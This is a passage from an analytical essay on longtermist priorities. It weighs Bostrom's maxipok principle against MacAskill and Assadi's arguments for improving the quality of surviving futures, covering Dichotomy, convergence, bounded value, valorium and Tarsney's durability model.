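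Completely solving the problem is also much more ambitious for quality than for survival. Making survival certain would guarantee something MacAskill already thinks is likely, while raising K to 100% would guarantee a future at Forethought's 99.99th percentile, about as good as the best one in ten thousand.

If we then discovered that the best feasible future was twice as good as we had thought, K would fall from 10% to 5%, and the ratio would rise from 36 to 76. But we would have no new way to improve the future, and any particular project would be worth as much relative to preventing extinction as before. If the best feasible future is very good, we have a reason to look for ways to get closer to it, but they may not exist.

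Forethought also considers how neglected each problem is. The US government values a statistical life at around $10 million, so reducing by 0.1 percentage points the risk of a catastrophe that would kill everyone in the country should be worth about $10,000 to each American and more than $1 trillion in total. Nobody expects the country to spend this much, but many people will want to prevent the catastrophe once they recognise the danger. Very few people, however, care how we use resources outside the solar system. Forethought guesses that work on the quality of the future is 10 to 100 times as neglected as work on survival.

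The other factor is tractability, and here some of the same facts count against work on quality. It is easier to warn people about a danger they already want to avoid than to make them care about something new. Some people may also resist, since they might prefer, for instance, that AI systems had no welfare rights, even if such rights would be better in the long run. One company can stockpile protective equipment, but rules for settling space would probably need international agreement. And if advanced AI arrives within a few years, new fields may not have time to develop. Forethought therefore guesses that work on quality is 10 to 100 times less tractable than work on survival.

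MacAskill and Trammell offer two arguments against greater pessimism. The first is that problems rarely differ as much in tractability as in size. Suppose that doubling the resources devoted to an ordinary problem solves 10% of it. For a problem a tenth as tractable, each doubling solves 1%, so solving 10% takes ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources. They think problems much harder than this usually show obvious signs of it, such as being impossible in theory or having no plausible plan for solving them.

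The second argument, which they find more persuasive, is that work on AI takeover and engineered pathogens also looked intractable a decade ago. They were sceptical themselves, and research and new organisations proved them wrong. This is evidence, but it comes from a few fields that succeeded, and we are less likely to remember those that made no progress. Nobody can test whether a law will still improve the world in a million years, whereas researchers working on AI takeover can test some of their methods on today's systems.

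If we multiply Forethought's estimates together, work on quality comes out 10 to 1,000 times as valuable as work on survival. The stated conclusion is only that the two are "at least in the same ballpark". MacAskill says he is too unsure about tractability to be confident in a stronger claim. His caution is sensible, since the estimates are guesses and an error in one could remove the whole advantage.

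### Separating the two kinds of impact

MacAskill and Trammell mostly compare problems, but someone who follows maxipok has to choose between actions. MacAskill and Assadi give a formula for this in *Beyond Existential Risk*. They compare each action x with a baseline b, in which we waste the time or money that we control. P and K have the same meanings as before, and the subscripts show which action we take. The overall impact of x is

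P_x K_x − P_b K_b = (P_x − P_b) K_b + P_x (K_x − K_b).

They call the first term on the right the action's existential impact, because it comes from changing the probability of catastrophe. The second term is its trajectory impact, which comes from changing the value of the future if no catastrophe happens.

The split between existential and trajectory impact is partly a matter of convention. Suppose an action doubles P from 0.40 to 0.80 and K from 0.10 to 0.20. Its overall impact is 0.16 − 0.04 = 0.12. On their formula, 0.04 of this is existential impact and 0.08 is trajectory impact. We could equally well measure the change in K at the old probability and the change in P at the new value, which would swap the two figures. Their formula counts the part of the gain that needs both changes as trajectory impact. The choice of formula matters little when the changes are small, as they usually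 are.

They use the formula to restate maxipok more precisely. In the highest-stakes decisions for the long-term future, any action that is near-best in overall impact is also close to near-best in existential impact. For example, "near-best" might mean achieving 90% of the greatest possible impact, and "close to near-best" 88%.

The restated principle allows that actions have some trajectory impact. It denies only that we could get the best results from an action that does little to reduce existential risk. Suppose our options in such a decision are:

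- Option A, with an existential impact of 10 and a trajectory impact of 0.
- Option B, with an existential impact of 2 and a trajectory impact of 8.

Both have an overall impact of 10, but B achieves only a fifth of the possible existential impact, so the principle is false. Without B, the principle holds.

Even if MacAskill and Assadi's version of maxipok were true, following Bostrom's wording and looking only at P could lead people to choose a worse action. If we replace B with an option C, which has an existential impact of 10.1 and a trajectory impact of −6, their principle remains true, because A is the only near-best action and does well on existential impact. But someone who maximized the probability of an OK outcome would choose C.

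### Strong World Government

MacAskill and Assadi's example of the strong world government, which removes this century's 1% risk of extinction from bioterrorism but makes the future 5% worse, involves this kind of mistake. If we count the value of a surviving civilization without this government as 1 and ignore other risks, then:

- The existential impact is (1.00 − 0.99) × 1 = +0.01.
- The trajectory impact is 1.00 × (0.95 − 1) = −0.05.
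- The overall impact is −0.04.

Maxipok recommends the government because it counts only the 0.01 gain in the probability of survival. The government would be worth accepting if it reduced the value of the future by less than 1%. This break-even point doesn't depend on how good the future is. If K were a tenth as large, both terms would shrink by the same factor and the government would still be the worse choice. A small risk of losing everything can be less bad than the certain loss of a larger fraction of the future's value.

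MacAskill and Assadi (2026) conclude in *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the longer paper, that following maxipok can be harmful as well as wasteful, because it can lead us to prevent an existential catastrophe in a way that makes the future worse.

The simplest reply in defense of maxipok is that Bostrom offered it as a rule of thumb and accepted that it would sometimes fail. One invented exception shows that the rule is not exact, but it could still be useful if exceptions are rare. MacAskill and Assadi need to show that important decisions often resemble the invented one.

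A second reply questions how the 5% loss arises. MacAskill and Assadi stipulate that the government makes every future 5% worse. In practice, one of the main reasons to fear a permanent authoritarian government is that it might become a terrible tyranny. Suppose the government has a 5% chance of destroying nearly all of the future's value and otherwise does no harm. The expected loss is still 5%, but it now comes from an existential catastrophe. P would fall from 0.99 to 0.95, and under maxipok we should refuse the government. Maxipok gives the wrong answer only to the extent that the government makes the future moderately worse, so the example is strongest if moderately worse futures are common.

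The defender can also point out that the example covers only one century of risk. If bioterrorists posed the same 1% risk in every century, the chance of surviving without the government would be about 95.1% over five centuries (0.99⁵) and 94.1% over six. A government that removed the risk for at least six centuries would be worth a 5% loss of quality. To reject it, we would have to expect the danger to end sooner, perhaps because people find better defences. MacAskill and Assadi can stipulate when the danger ends, but someone facing a real decision would have to estimate it.

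Finally, a defender might say that P is easier to estimate than K. People who dislike authoritarian governments may too readily conclude that such a government would make the future 5% worse, and people who like them may conclude that it would do no harm. A simple rule could protect us from this bias. But P is also hard to estimate. One reader of *Against Maxipok* objected that we do not know how to reduce existential risk, since we cannot tell whether it is safer to slow AI down or to build it before less careful people do. And if we ignore K, we are assuming that our actions do not change it, which is a bad estimate in this example.

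### Actions they recommend instead

MacAskill and Assadi think that the coming century may bring lock-in, which means entering a state that civilization is extremely unlikely ever to leave. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do intellectual work of all kinds at about a human level, could make this possible by enforcing laws or institutions indefinitely. They recommend several kinds of work:

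- **Changing when lock-in happens.** Countries could agree to limits on AI development that delay AGI and give people more time to deliberate. Major treaties could include clauses that make them lapse unless countries renew them. A temporary ban on claiming resources in space could prevent a hasty division.
- **Improving what gets locked in.** Advocates could try to make sure that no single country or company dominates the institutions that govern AGI. They could also encourage moral reflection before the important decisions, and try to have humble and morally motivated people design the institutions, rather than ideologues or potential dictators.
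- **Influencing who holds resources and what they value.** This includes promoting better moral views, working on the rights of digital beings before those rights become fixed, and trying to preserve the power of democracies relative to authoritarian states.
- **Building better ways to decide.** Examples are better global coordination and moral deliberation, and better procedures for handing over powers of government to AI systems.

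MacAskill wants society to reach what he calls viatopia, a state from which it can guide itself towards near-best outcomes, whatever they turn out to be. He prefers this to steering towards a particular ideal future, because we have almost no idea what the best feasible futures would look like. In viatopia, existential risk would probably be very low, many moral views could flourish, and people would make major decisions thoughtfully while many possible futures were still open. This is close to the position that Bostrom hoped humanity would reach before choosing its future.

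The practical disagreement is narrower than the theoretical one. A follower of maxipok might well support an agreement to delay AGI, since it would give researchers more time to make AI safe, or support efforts to prevent a permanent dictatorship. They would have less reason to care whether digital beings get slightly better legal rights, or whether countries divide up distant star systems a little more wisely. MacAskill and Assadi think these could be among the most important decisions of the century.

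Nobody has yet shown that work on these decisions would succeed. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill writes that the case for this work ultimately depends on how compelling the concrete actions are, and he describes those he lists as only potential actions at this stage.

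## Whether surviving futures are either near-best or nearly worthless

The case against maxipok depends on moderately good futures being reasonably common. If nearly every future in which humanity survives is about as good as it could be, people who care about the long term can concentrate on survival. Bostrom suggested something like this in his 2013 reply to Beckstead, and MacAskill and Assadi turned it into a precise claim they call Dichotomy.

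### From two clusters to maxipok

According to Dichotomy, the difference that intelligent life from Earth makes to the value of the universe has a probability distribution that is "very strongly bimodal, no matter what actions we take". One peak lies at or near zero and the other at some high value, with little probability in between. On this view, our actions can do little more than shift probability from one peak to the other.

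"Near zero" means small compared with the best futures, so a future in the low cluster could still be far better than today's world.

Maxipok does not follow from Dichotomy alone, so *Beyond Existential Risk* adds two assumptions. The first is that we can meaningfully change the probability of the low cluster, and the second is that moving a future within a cluster matters very little compared with moving it between clusters. Under these assumptions, improving the futures in which we avoid catastrophe does only a little good, so an action whose overall impact is close to the best available must get nearly all of that impact from reducing existential risk.

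For example, suppose futures in the low cluster are worth 0, futures in the high cluster are worth 99 or 100, and the high cluster has an 80% probability. Raising every future in the high cluster to 100 would add at most 0.8 points in expectation. Cutting the probability of the low cluster by five percentage points would add about 5 points.

MacAskill and Assadi call the two assumptions fairly innocuous and do not challenge them, but the first has to be stronger than it sounds. If the best available project cut the risk by only half a percentage point, it would add about 0.5 points, which is less than 0.8. So the high cluster must be narrow compared with what we can achieve by reducing risk, not just compared with the gap between the clusters.

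We can think of the value of the future as the product of the resources people control, how good their aims are, and how efficiently they pursue them. The distribution of resources might well have two peaks, since a civilization that starts settling other star systems could go on to reach most of those within range, while one that never starts has only its own. Aims and efficiency have no obvious gap between high and low values, so a defender of Dichotomy has to explain why intermediate values are rare for them too.

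### Convergence on the best society

One explanation is that societies above some ethical threshold drift towards the best possible society, while those below it drift towards worthlessness. *Beyond Existential Risk* compares this to a planet's gravity, which either captures a passing object or lets it escape. A civilization good enough to achieve 1% of the possible value would go on to achieve, say, 90%.

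People might converge because they discover what is morally right and act on it. Cultural evolution might also push every society towards the same arrangement. That arrangement could be far from ideal, but futures would still fall into two clusters if nearly every surviving civilization ended up with it.

An immortal dictator might escape both mechanisms. A dictator with no rivals faces no competitive pressure, so convergence would require them to discover what is valuable and then promote it. They might learn what is valuable and not care. If moral beliefs motivate people strongly, the dictator might avoid learning it to protect their present aims. The society they ruled could be anywhere from the worst possible to the best. Even without a dictator, earlier decisions might stop people from acting on their moral beliefs, and people who understood the evolutionary pressures might coordinate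 to resist them.

There is a better argument for convergence, which starts from the fact that future people may be enormously rich. Suppose a person's preferences have the form

U = f(x) + g(y),

where x is spending on themselves and y is spending on moral ends. Each extra dollar of x matters less than the one before, while each extra dollar of y matters about as much as the last. For instance, take U = ln x + y ÷ 1,000,000. This person cares very little about morality, and spends only on themselves until x reaches $1 million. After that, every further dollar does more for their preferences if they spend it on moral ends. With $500,000 they give nothing, with $2 million they give half, and with $1 billion they give 99.9%. If nearly everyone has at least a weak preference for the good, most of the resources in the cosmos would go towards it.

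But the extra money goes to whichever desire fades most slowly, and that desire need not be a moral one. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill give examples of selfish desires that might never fade, such as wanting 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, or wanting more and more galaxies as collector's items. Rivalry can have the same effect. Only one person can be the richest, so no amount of wealth can satisfy everyone who wants to be. Even people who spend their fortunes on moral ends may choose the wrong ones, such as filling the universe with temples to their favoured god.

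Today's billionaires do not clearly support the argument that much greater wealth would greatly raise the share people spend on others. They own about $16 trillion, which would yield about $800 billion a year at a 5% real return, and they give away around $50 billion a year, or 6% of that return. Forethought treats this as weak evidence against the argument. It is weak partly because some billionaires may plan to give later, and because the argument is about people millions or billions of times richer than we are.

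Convergence on the best society also requires people to want what is best, whatever that turns out to be. Someone might devote their life to fighting poverty because they believe it is best, yet carry on if they learned that something else was better. Forethought thinks that most people today are like this, and would not follow advice they disliked from a more reflective version of themselves.

Current agreement about the value of health, wealth and freedom may be misleading, because these goods are useful for almost any goal. A hedonist, who values only pleasant experience, and someone who values people getting what they want will both favour curing diseases. With much better technology, the hedonist might create beings in undifferentiated bliss who have hardly any desires, which the other would consider a waste.

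Past moral progress is also an unreliable guide to the future. We judge it by modern values, so history naturally seems to have moved towards them. Some of the change came from pressure rather than insight. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 after intense pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Many reforms happened because mistreated people protested, but chickens cannot organise, and people may design digital minds that never complain.

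Forethought's main argument against convergence covers both realist and antirealist views of morality. If there are moral facts independent of what anyone thinks, people might come to agree on them, but the truth could be strange and demanding, and knowing it might not motivate them to act on it. If there are no such facts, it is hard to see why people with different starting points should end up with exactly the same values. Two people could both become classical utilitarians and still disagree about which experiences are best and which physical structures produce them most efficiently. Each might then think the other's ideal future would lose most of the possible value.

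This is a good reason to doubt exact agreement, but rough agreement would be enough if many different futures were nearly as good as the best. A reader of MacAskill and Assadi also suggested that people who want to do whatever is best would be uncertain about morality. Theorems about rational agreement suggest that if these people pooled their information, their probabilities for different moral theories would converge, and so would the futures they chose. But the theorems assume that everyone starts with the same prior probabilities, and Forethought doubts that this is true of people's moral views. People could also agree and still be wrong, so the future they chose might be mediocre.

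### An upper limit on value

If value has an upper limit and many futures come close to it, near-best futures would be easy to reach. *Beyond Existential Risk* supports this with the example of Common-sense Utopia. In this future, a hundred billion people are alive at any time, on Earth or beyond, all of them wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that does not harm others. Science advances safely, bargaining has replaced war, nature has recovered, and animals and digital beings suffer very little.

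MacAskill and Assadi find it intuitive that a guarantee of Common-sense Utopia is better than a gamble with a 0.1% chance of some other future, however good, and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. They take this to suggest that Common-sense Utopia has a significant fraction of the greatest possible value. But turning down the gamble shows only that Common-sense Utopia is worth more than a thousandth as much as the best future.

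In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) define value by gambles of this kind and set a higher standard. They call a future "mostly great" if it is worth at least half as much as the best feasible one. Someone who thinks Common-sense Utopia is mostly great should prefer it to a gamble with a 49% chance of the best feasible future and a 51% chance of extinction. Many people would turn down that gamble, and Moorhouse and MacAskill themselves think the easy view has intuitive appeal.

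To see how a limit on value could produce Dichotomy, suppose that the value of an outcome is V = tanh(W), where W is everyone's total wellbeing in some unit. V rises almost in a straight line at first and then levels off towards 1. It is about 0.76 when W = 1, 0.96 when W = 2 and almost exactly 1 when W = 10.

If Common-sense Utopia has W = 2, it is worth 0.96 and a future five times as large is worth barely more, so any decent surviving civilization would be near-best. But if Common-sense Utopia has W = 0.000001, doubling its population roughly doubles its value, and most of the possible value lies in much larger futures. If the world already has W = 10, little is left to gain, and the usual case for longtermism fails. The limit therefore has to be low enough that most surviving futures approach it, but high enough that we are not already near it.

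A limit on value also avoids fanaticism, the problem Beckstead ran into. In the St Petersburg game, a coin is tossed until it lands heads, and the prize doubles with each toss. The expected prize is infinite, so someone who maximizes expected money should pay any price to play. If value has a limit, there is a limit to how much they should pay.

But if the limit applies to the value of the whole universe, the best choice today depends on the distant past, as Beckstead noted, and on whether there are happy aliens in distant galaxies. If there are vast numbers of aliens, humanity can change the total only slightly. Any smooth curve is almost straight over a short enough stretch, so someone with this view would in practice value additional wellbeing in proportion to its amount, and the advantage of a low limit would disappear.

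A defender could apply the limit only to the difference that humanity makes. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this makes good futures easy to reach only if the view also combines good and bad in a particular way. Suppose we limit the total value of good things, put a similar limit on the total disvalue of bad things, and subtract the second total from the first. If one solar system's worth of good things brings us most of the way to the first limit, one solar system's worth of bad things brings us most of the way to the second. A civilization spread over all the stars we could reach would then fall short of "mostly great" if even one of its star systems was terrible.

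If we instead subtract the bad from the good before applying the limit, a great many futures are near-best. But a near-best future could then consist of a million galaxies of misery, a million galaxies of happiness that exactly balance them, and one solar system of Common-sense Utopia. Moorhouse and MacAskill find this strange, because a tiny change in the balance could turn a future no better than extinction into one of the best.

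The most serious difficulty is that badness does not seem to have a limit. *Beyond Existential Risk* imagines Common-sense Infernotopia, in which people have used all the resources of the solar system to support a huge number of beings in excruciating pain. Making it ten times as large seems to make it about ten times as bad. If so, we should accept a gamble between painless extinction and the larger version only if the probability of the larger version is below 10%. (The paper gives this condition the wrong way round.)

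If goodness has a low limit and badness has none, bad futures vary continuously in how bad they are, and preventing the worst of them can matter more than anything else. There are about 10²² star systems within reach. If Common-sense Utopia is already close to the limit on goodness, human survival has negative expected value when the chance that people would fill all these systems with suffering exceeds about one in 10²². Someone with this view might have to favour extinction, which is very far from maxipok's recommendation.

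One reader of MacAskill and Assadi doubted that the future would contain many lives worse than death, since people able to end such lives would do so. The exception would be suffering created on purpose to threaten altruists. This is a reasonable point about free adults, but it does not cover animals on factory farms or digital minds whose owners control whether they run. MacAskill and Assadi's argument also needs only a minute probability of a terrible future.

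### The best uses of resources

Futures could fall into two clusters even if societies do not converge and value has no limit. This could happen if some good, which MacAskill and Assadi call valorium, produces far more value per unit of resources than anything else. If classical hedonism is true, valorium might be the kind of computer that produces the most pleasure per joule. A civilization that devoted itself to producing valorium would have an enormously good future, and almost any other civilization would achieve close to nothing by comparison.

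*Beyond Existential Risk* gives this claim, Extremity of the Best, a definite threshold. It compares two groups of likely uses of resources if humanity survives. A use's efficiency is the moral value it would produce per unit of resources. The first group contains uses at least 90% as efficient as the most efficient one. The second contains the other uses that do some good, except any at least 90% as efficient as the use at the 99.9th percentile. Extremity of the Best is true if the second group's average efficiency is less than a thousandth of the first's.

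The definition concerns likely uses, so the fact that almost every possible arrangement of matter is worthless does not help. Almost no arrangement of matter is a working car either, but cars exist because people set out to build them. Similarly, some people in the future will presumably try to do as much good as possible, which makes the best uses more likely than they would be by chance.

Some people have reported valuing brief experiences far more than ordinary life. The philosopher Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. The novelist Fyodor Dostoevsky wrote that one could give up ten years of life for a few seconds of the bliss he felt during epileptic seizures. If "a few seconds" means five, he valued that bliss about 60 million times as much as ordinary life. Moorhouse and MacAskill think both men were probably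 exaggerating and doubt they would have made the trade.

In one preliminary survey, over half of respondents rated their most intense experience as at least twice as intense as their second most intense, and many gave much higher ratios. This suggests that a few experiences are far more intense than the rest, but a ratio of two is much smaller than a ratio of a thousand.

The psychology of perception suggests the opposite. According to Weber-Fechner laws, the strength of a sensation rises with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, so each tenfold increase in the stimulus adds the same amount to the sensation. Our perception of light, sound and weight roughly follows such laws, and some evidence suggests that pleasure does too. But such a law might hold within each kind of experience while the kinds differ enormously in value. Holding newborn twins may be less than twice as good as holding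 one baby, while both are many times better than eating ice cream.

Two hypothetical choices also count against Extremity of the Best. Suppose you could have either ten years as good as the best moments of your life, or a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best possible experience, with a neutral existence otherwise. Or suppose the alternative to the ten good years were three days of the best possible experience, about one part in 1,200 of ten years, followed by neutral years. If the best possible experience were several thousand times better than the best you have known, you should take the gamble in the first case and the three days in the second. Most people would probably prefer the ten good years in both cases, or at least be unsure.

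These intuitions have two weaknesses. The first, which MacAskill and Assadi acknowledge, is that we may be unable to imagine the best experiences. We did not evolve to be happy, and natural selection may have made agony easier to produce than joy because an animal can lose all chance of reproducing within minutes but cannot gain as much so quickly. Other minds might have joys as intense as our worst pains. The second weakness is that the choices compare the best possible experience with the best human ones, while the definition compares the best uses of resources with the average of other likely uses. If future people spent most of their resources on monuments and mediocre entertainment, the ratio could exceed a thousand even if our intuitions about the choices were correct.

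There is even less evidence about other theories of value. If appreciating beauty is good in itself, it is hard to know how to test whether the deepest possible appreciation is a thousand times better than enjoying a sunset. *Beyond Existential Risk* concludes that we should be agnostic.

Moorhouse and MacAskill are more confident that the best futures are a narrow target. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so if value is proportional to resources, an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of what was possible. A civilization could also fall far short through a single large mistake, such as treating digital beings as property or filling the universe with blissful minds when friendship and knowledge matter too.

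They illustrate this with a model in which value is the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average future is worth about 0.03, one at the 75th percentile is worth only 0.034, and one at the 99.9th percentile is worth about 0.48. Only about 1.5% of futures are worth at least half as much as the 99.9th-percentile future, but about a fifth are worth at least a tenth as much. The probabilities fall smoothly from a single peak near zero. A narrow target therefore makes most futures poor compared with the best, but it does not produce the second cluster that Dichotomy requires. That cluster would form only if people deliberately aimed at the best and succeeded.

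Even if Extremity of the Best did produce two clusters, it would be a poor argument for concentrating on survival. Suppose humanity has a 20% chance of extinction and, if it survives, a 10% chance of devoting itself to valorium. Every other surviving future loses nearly all the value and so counts as an existential catastrophe, which makes the probability of an OK outcome 0.80 × 0.10 = 8%. As with MacAskill's figures for P and K, adding a percentage point to the chance of valorium given survival is worth eight times as much as adding a point to the chance of survival. Maxipok would then recommend work on our descendants' values, unless adding a point that way was more than eight times as hard.

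### Dividing the resources

The three defences share a further problem, which is that different groups might control different parts of the cosmos and use them in different ways. If one group devoted 30% of the resources to valorium and the others did little of value, the future would be worth about 30% of the best. The future would also have intermediate value if only some societies converged on the best, or if individuals split their resources between selfish and moral ends. MacAskill and Assadi add that we might influence the shares, since having slightly more people with better moral views when space settlement begins could make the future slightly better forever.

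An upper limit on value offers some protection, because even a small group might produce enough good to come close to that limit. The protection is much weaker if other groups produce bad things and badness has no limit.

A reader replied that division could support Dichotomy. With vast numbers of groups, their differences would average out, so almost every surviving future would have about the same value, and the main task would be to avoid extinction before the division. This is correct if the groups are independent. Suppose each has a 30% chance of using its share well. With ten equal groups, the total share used well typically differs from 30% by about 14 percentage points, but with a million it differs by about 0.05. If the groups all came from the same few countries or relied on the same AI advisers, though, they would tend to succeed or fail together, and the total could vary a lot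 however many groups there were.

The reply also assumes that we cannot change the average, which does not follow from the average being smooth. If work on values before the division raised every group's chance from 30% to 31%, that would be worth as much as raising the probability of survival from 80% to about 82.7%.

Trade is a more promising way for a divided universe to reach a near-best future. In one of Forethought's examples, most people want something like Common-sense Utopia and a minority are total utilitarians. The majority could turn the Milky Way into their utopia and leave all the other reachable galaxies to the minority, and both groups would get nearly everything they wanted.

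Trade works less well between groups that value every galaxy equally but want to use it differently. Forethought guesses that if one person in a thousand has the right kind of altruistic preferences, such people would make up only about 1% of those whose desire for resources does not fade as they gain more. Threats could also destroy much of the value. Someone who did not care about animals could threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them unless those who did care gave up resources. If suffering weighs heavily, carrying out a few such threats could outweigh a great deal of good.

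MacAskill has revised his estimate in both directions in response to these arguments. In *What We Owe the Future*, he put the expected value of the future, if we survive, at less than 1% of what it could be. He later raised this to nearly 10%, and then settled on 5 to 10%. An average of 7% is consistent with Dichotomy, if 7% of surviving futures are near-best and the rest almost worthless, but it is also consistent with nearly every surviving future being worth about 7%.

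### Averaging over theories

The other general objection is based on our uncertainty about how the value of futures is distributed. Suppose we are 50% confident that futures are worth either 0 or 100, and otherwise think that their values are spread evenly between 0 and 100. Averaging the two distributions puts 40% of the probability between 10 and 90, so the overall distribution is not dichotomous.

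*Beyond Existential Risk* considers the reply that the theories may disagree about how much is at stake as well as how futures are distributed. If the best futures are worth 100,000 according to the first theory and 100 according to the second, then every future under the second is worth close to nothing compared with the best ones under the first. The average distribution would then have two clusters after all, even though we are only 50% confident in the first theory.

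Whether this reply works depends on how we compare value between moral theories, and philosophers disagree about which method to use and even about whether such comparisons make sense. One method assumes that the difference in value between the best possible outcome and an outcome worth nothing is the same in every theory, which rules out the reply by construction. Another assumes that some everyday difference, such as how bad it is to stub a toe, is the same in every theory, which makes the best futures far better if Extremity of the Best is true than if it is false.

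The reply has less force for the other two defences. None of the five methods the paper considers makes the best outcomes better when value has a limit. A defender of convergence might argue that if societies do not converge on the good, there are no objective moral facts, and so much less is at stake. MacAskill and Assadi answer that people could ignore moral facts even if they exist. One forum reader also doubted that the absence of objective moral facts would lower the stakes, since someone who cares about the poor can feel obliged to help them either way.

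For Extremity of the Best, MacAskill and Assadi's main answer is that the reply leads to fanaticism. If we give extra weight to a theory on which the best uses are 1,000 times better than the rest, we should also consider theories on which they are 100,000 or ten billion times better. Suppose we are 90% confident in a ratio of ten, 9% confident in a ratio of 1,000 and 0.9% confident in a ratio of 100,000. These contribute 9, 90 and 900 to the expected ratio, so the least likely theory contributes the most. If we keep adding theories in this way, the expected value of the best uses may exceed any finite number, as in the St Petersburg game.

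This is a good reason to distrust the reply, but MacAskill has used similar reasoning elsewhere. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that even if we are only uncertain whether a few uses of resources are vastly better than the rest, our expected distribution should have this shape, which makes their argument fairly robust. In *Convergence and Compromise*, Forethought suggests acting mainly as if humans, aliens and AI systems would all tend towards the same values under good conditions. One reason is that MacAskill thinks he would care more about what happened to the cosmos if they did, though he calls this much more debatable than his other reason. A defender of Dichotomy could fairly ask why stakes should count in these arguments and not in theirs. MacAskill and Assadi can still reply that the division of resources would spread out the value of the future even if the best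 uses were a million times better.

### A weaker claim

Readers who replied to the 2026 paper defended parts of Dichotomy more than the whole. One thought it very likely that the best uses of resources are far better than most others, which supports the third defence. But this reader expected the value of the future to depend mainly on whether people set up a thorough process of reflection, and on what percentage of resources they then used as it recommended. That percentage could be anywhere from 0 to 100, so the reader's overall view does not support Dichotomy.

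The closest thing to a defence comes from Cotton-Barratt, in his collected forum comments (*All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*). He thinks that MacAskill and Assadi chose an implausibly strong version of Dichotomy because they were attacking an implausibly strong version of maxipok, and he doubts that Bostrom would have accepted either. A rule of thumb cannot be true or false, so he would judge maxipok by how often it gives good advice compared with other rules people might adopt.

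He finds a weaker claim much more plausible, namely that most lock-ins that would predictably take us away from the best outcomes would leave us with less than 10% of the value we could otherwise have expected. These lock-ins would themselves be existential catastrophes, so people who followed maxipok would already try to prevent them. He accepts some exceptions, such as an even split of the universe between a civilization that uses its half well and one that does not.

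The weaker claim avoids most of the objections to Dichotomy, because it allows the value of futures to vary continuously and concerns only the effects of lock-in. But it needs its own argument, and the multiplicative model in *No Easy Eutopia* does not supply one. Suppose that a lock-in fixes one factor at a random level between 0 and 1, and that people would otherwise have got this factor exactly right. The future then loses more than 90% of its value only if the level is below 0.1, which happens one time in ten. In this model, Cotton-Barratt's claim holds only if lock-ins usually fix several important factors at once, or fix one very badly. A permanent dictatorship might do both, while a flawed treaty on mining asteroids probably would not.

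### Evidence that could change the odds

Reflection with the help of advanced AI could provide direct evidence about convergence. Forethought expects that people will eventually be able to run huge numbers of simulated reflections from different starting points and by different methods. The first defence would look much stronger if people with very different values, and AI systems with very different training, tended to reach the same conclusions, and much weaker if small initial differences led to large final ones. We would also need to know how many people act on conclusions they dislike.

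Data on giving could also help test the argument from wealth, which predicts that the share people give to moral ends will eventually rise steeply as they become richer. If the share stayed near 6% as fortunes grew a thousandfold, that would be strong evidence against the argument. Even a steep rise would not show whether the donors had good aims.

Better measurements of intense experiences could show how much they vary in human brains, but would be weak evidence about minds with a very different structure. The evidence about the upper limit on value is mostly the reader's own judgement about gambles. Someone who would give up Common-sense Utopia for a 60% chance of the best feasible future, with extinction otherwise, thinks that utopia is worth at most 60% of the best, and so has some reason to doubt that near-best futures are easy to reach.

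Politics may provide the earliest evidence about how resources will be divided. If a single government or company gained lasting control of AGI and space settlement, the future would depend on one set of aims, so an excellent or nearly worthless outcome would be more likely. If many countries agreed to share the resources of space and kept to the agreement, intermediate futures would become much more likely.

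## Whether effects short of catastrophe last and can be foreseen

If nothing we do now has a lasting effect on which surviving future comes about, there would be reason to put survival first, even if those futures vary widely in value. Extinction is permanent, but people keep changing their laws, values and governments. A reform that improves life for two centuries adds almost nothing to the value of a future that lasts a billion years. On this view, K could have been much higher or lower, but we cannot change it.

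### The washing-out hypothesis

Greaves and MacAskill consider a general version of this worry, the washing-out hypothesis, as an objection to strong longtermism. On this hypothesis, the expected difference in value between two actions shrinks so fast as we look further ahead that the near-term effects matter most. The hypothesis is about expected effects, so it is compatible with the idea that small acts, like helping someone cross the road in Greaves's example, may change the far future unpredictably.

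Greaves and MacAskill accept that the hypothesis is true of some decisions. To show how it could be false of others, they define a persistent state as a condition that the world tends to stay in for an extremely long time once it gets there. If the world may soon settle into one of two such states, one much better than the other, and we can change the odds now, the effect of what we do will last as long as the state does.

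Extinction fits this description, because humanity would almost certainly not evolve again. But Greaves and MacAskill also describe persistent states in which civilization continues. A superintelligent AI might take over, or an authoritarian country might build such an AI well before anyone else, conquer the world, and use AI police and an AI army to make rebellion impossible. The country's ruler could then hand control to an AI successor with the same aims. If such states would last, Greaves and MacAskill's answer to the washing-out hypothesis gives some support to work on the quality of the future as well as on survival.

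### The yearly chance of losing a gain

The philosopher Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, gives a way to measure how much durability matters. Suppose we try to put the world into a better state, and let p be the amount by which we raise the probability of success. Let v be how much better that state is per year, and r the yearly rate of events after which it no longer matters what we did. In the simplest version of the model, humanity stays in the solar system and the value of each year is constant. The expected value of the attempt is then

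p × v × ∫ e^(−rt) dt,

where the integral runs until the solar system becomes uninhabitable. The term e^(−rt) is the probability that no such event has happened by time t. Unless r is tiny, the integral comes to about 1/r, the average wait for the first event, so the attempt is worth roughly p × v ÷ r.

Tarsney applies this to a philanthropist with a million dollars to spend on reducing existential risk. He assumes that if everyone worked on nothing else for a thousand years, humanity's chance of surviving those years would rise by one percentage point. The philanthropist's proportional share of that gain is p = 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. He also assumes that later civilization produces six billion healthy years of life annually. If r is one in a million per year, the grant is worth

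2 × 10⁻¹⁴ × 6 × 10⁹ ÷ 10⁻⁶ = 120 healthy years of life.

The same money would buy about 10,000 healthy years if spent on public health in poor countries. The grant does more good only if r is below about 1.2 in a hundred million per year. That is a very demanding condition for a civilization confined to one star. However, Tarsney deliberately chose pessimistic inputs. If p is 10⁻¹⁰ and future civilization is a hundred times as valuable per year, the grant does more good whenever r is below about 0.6% a year.

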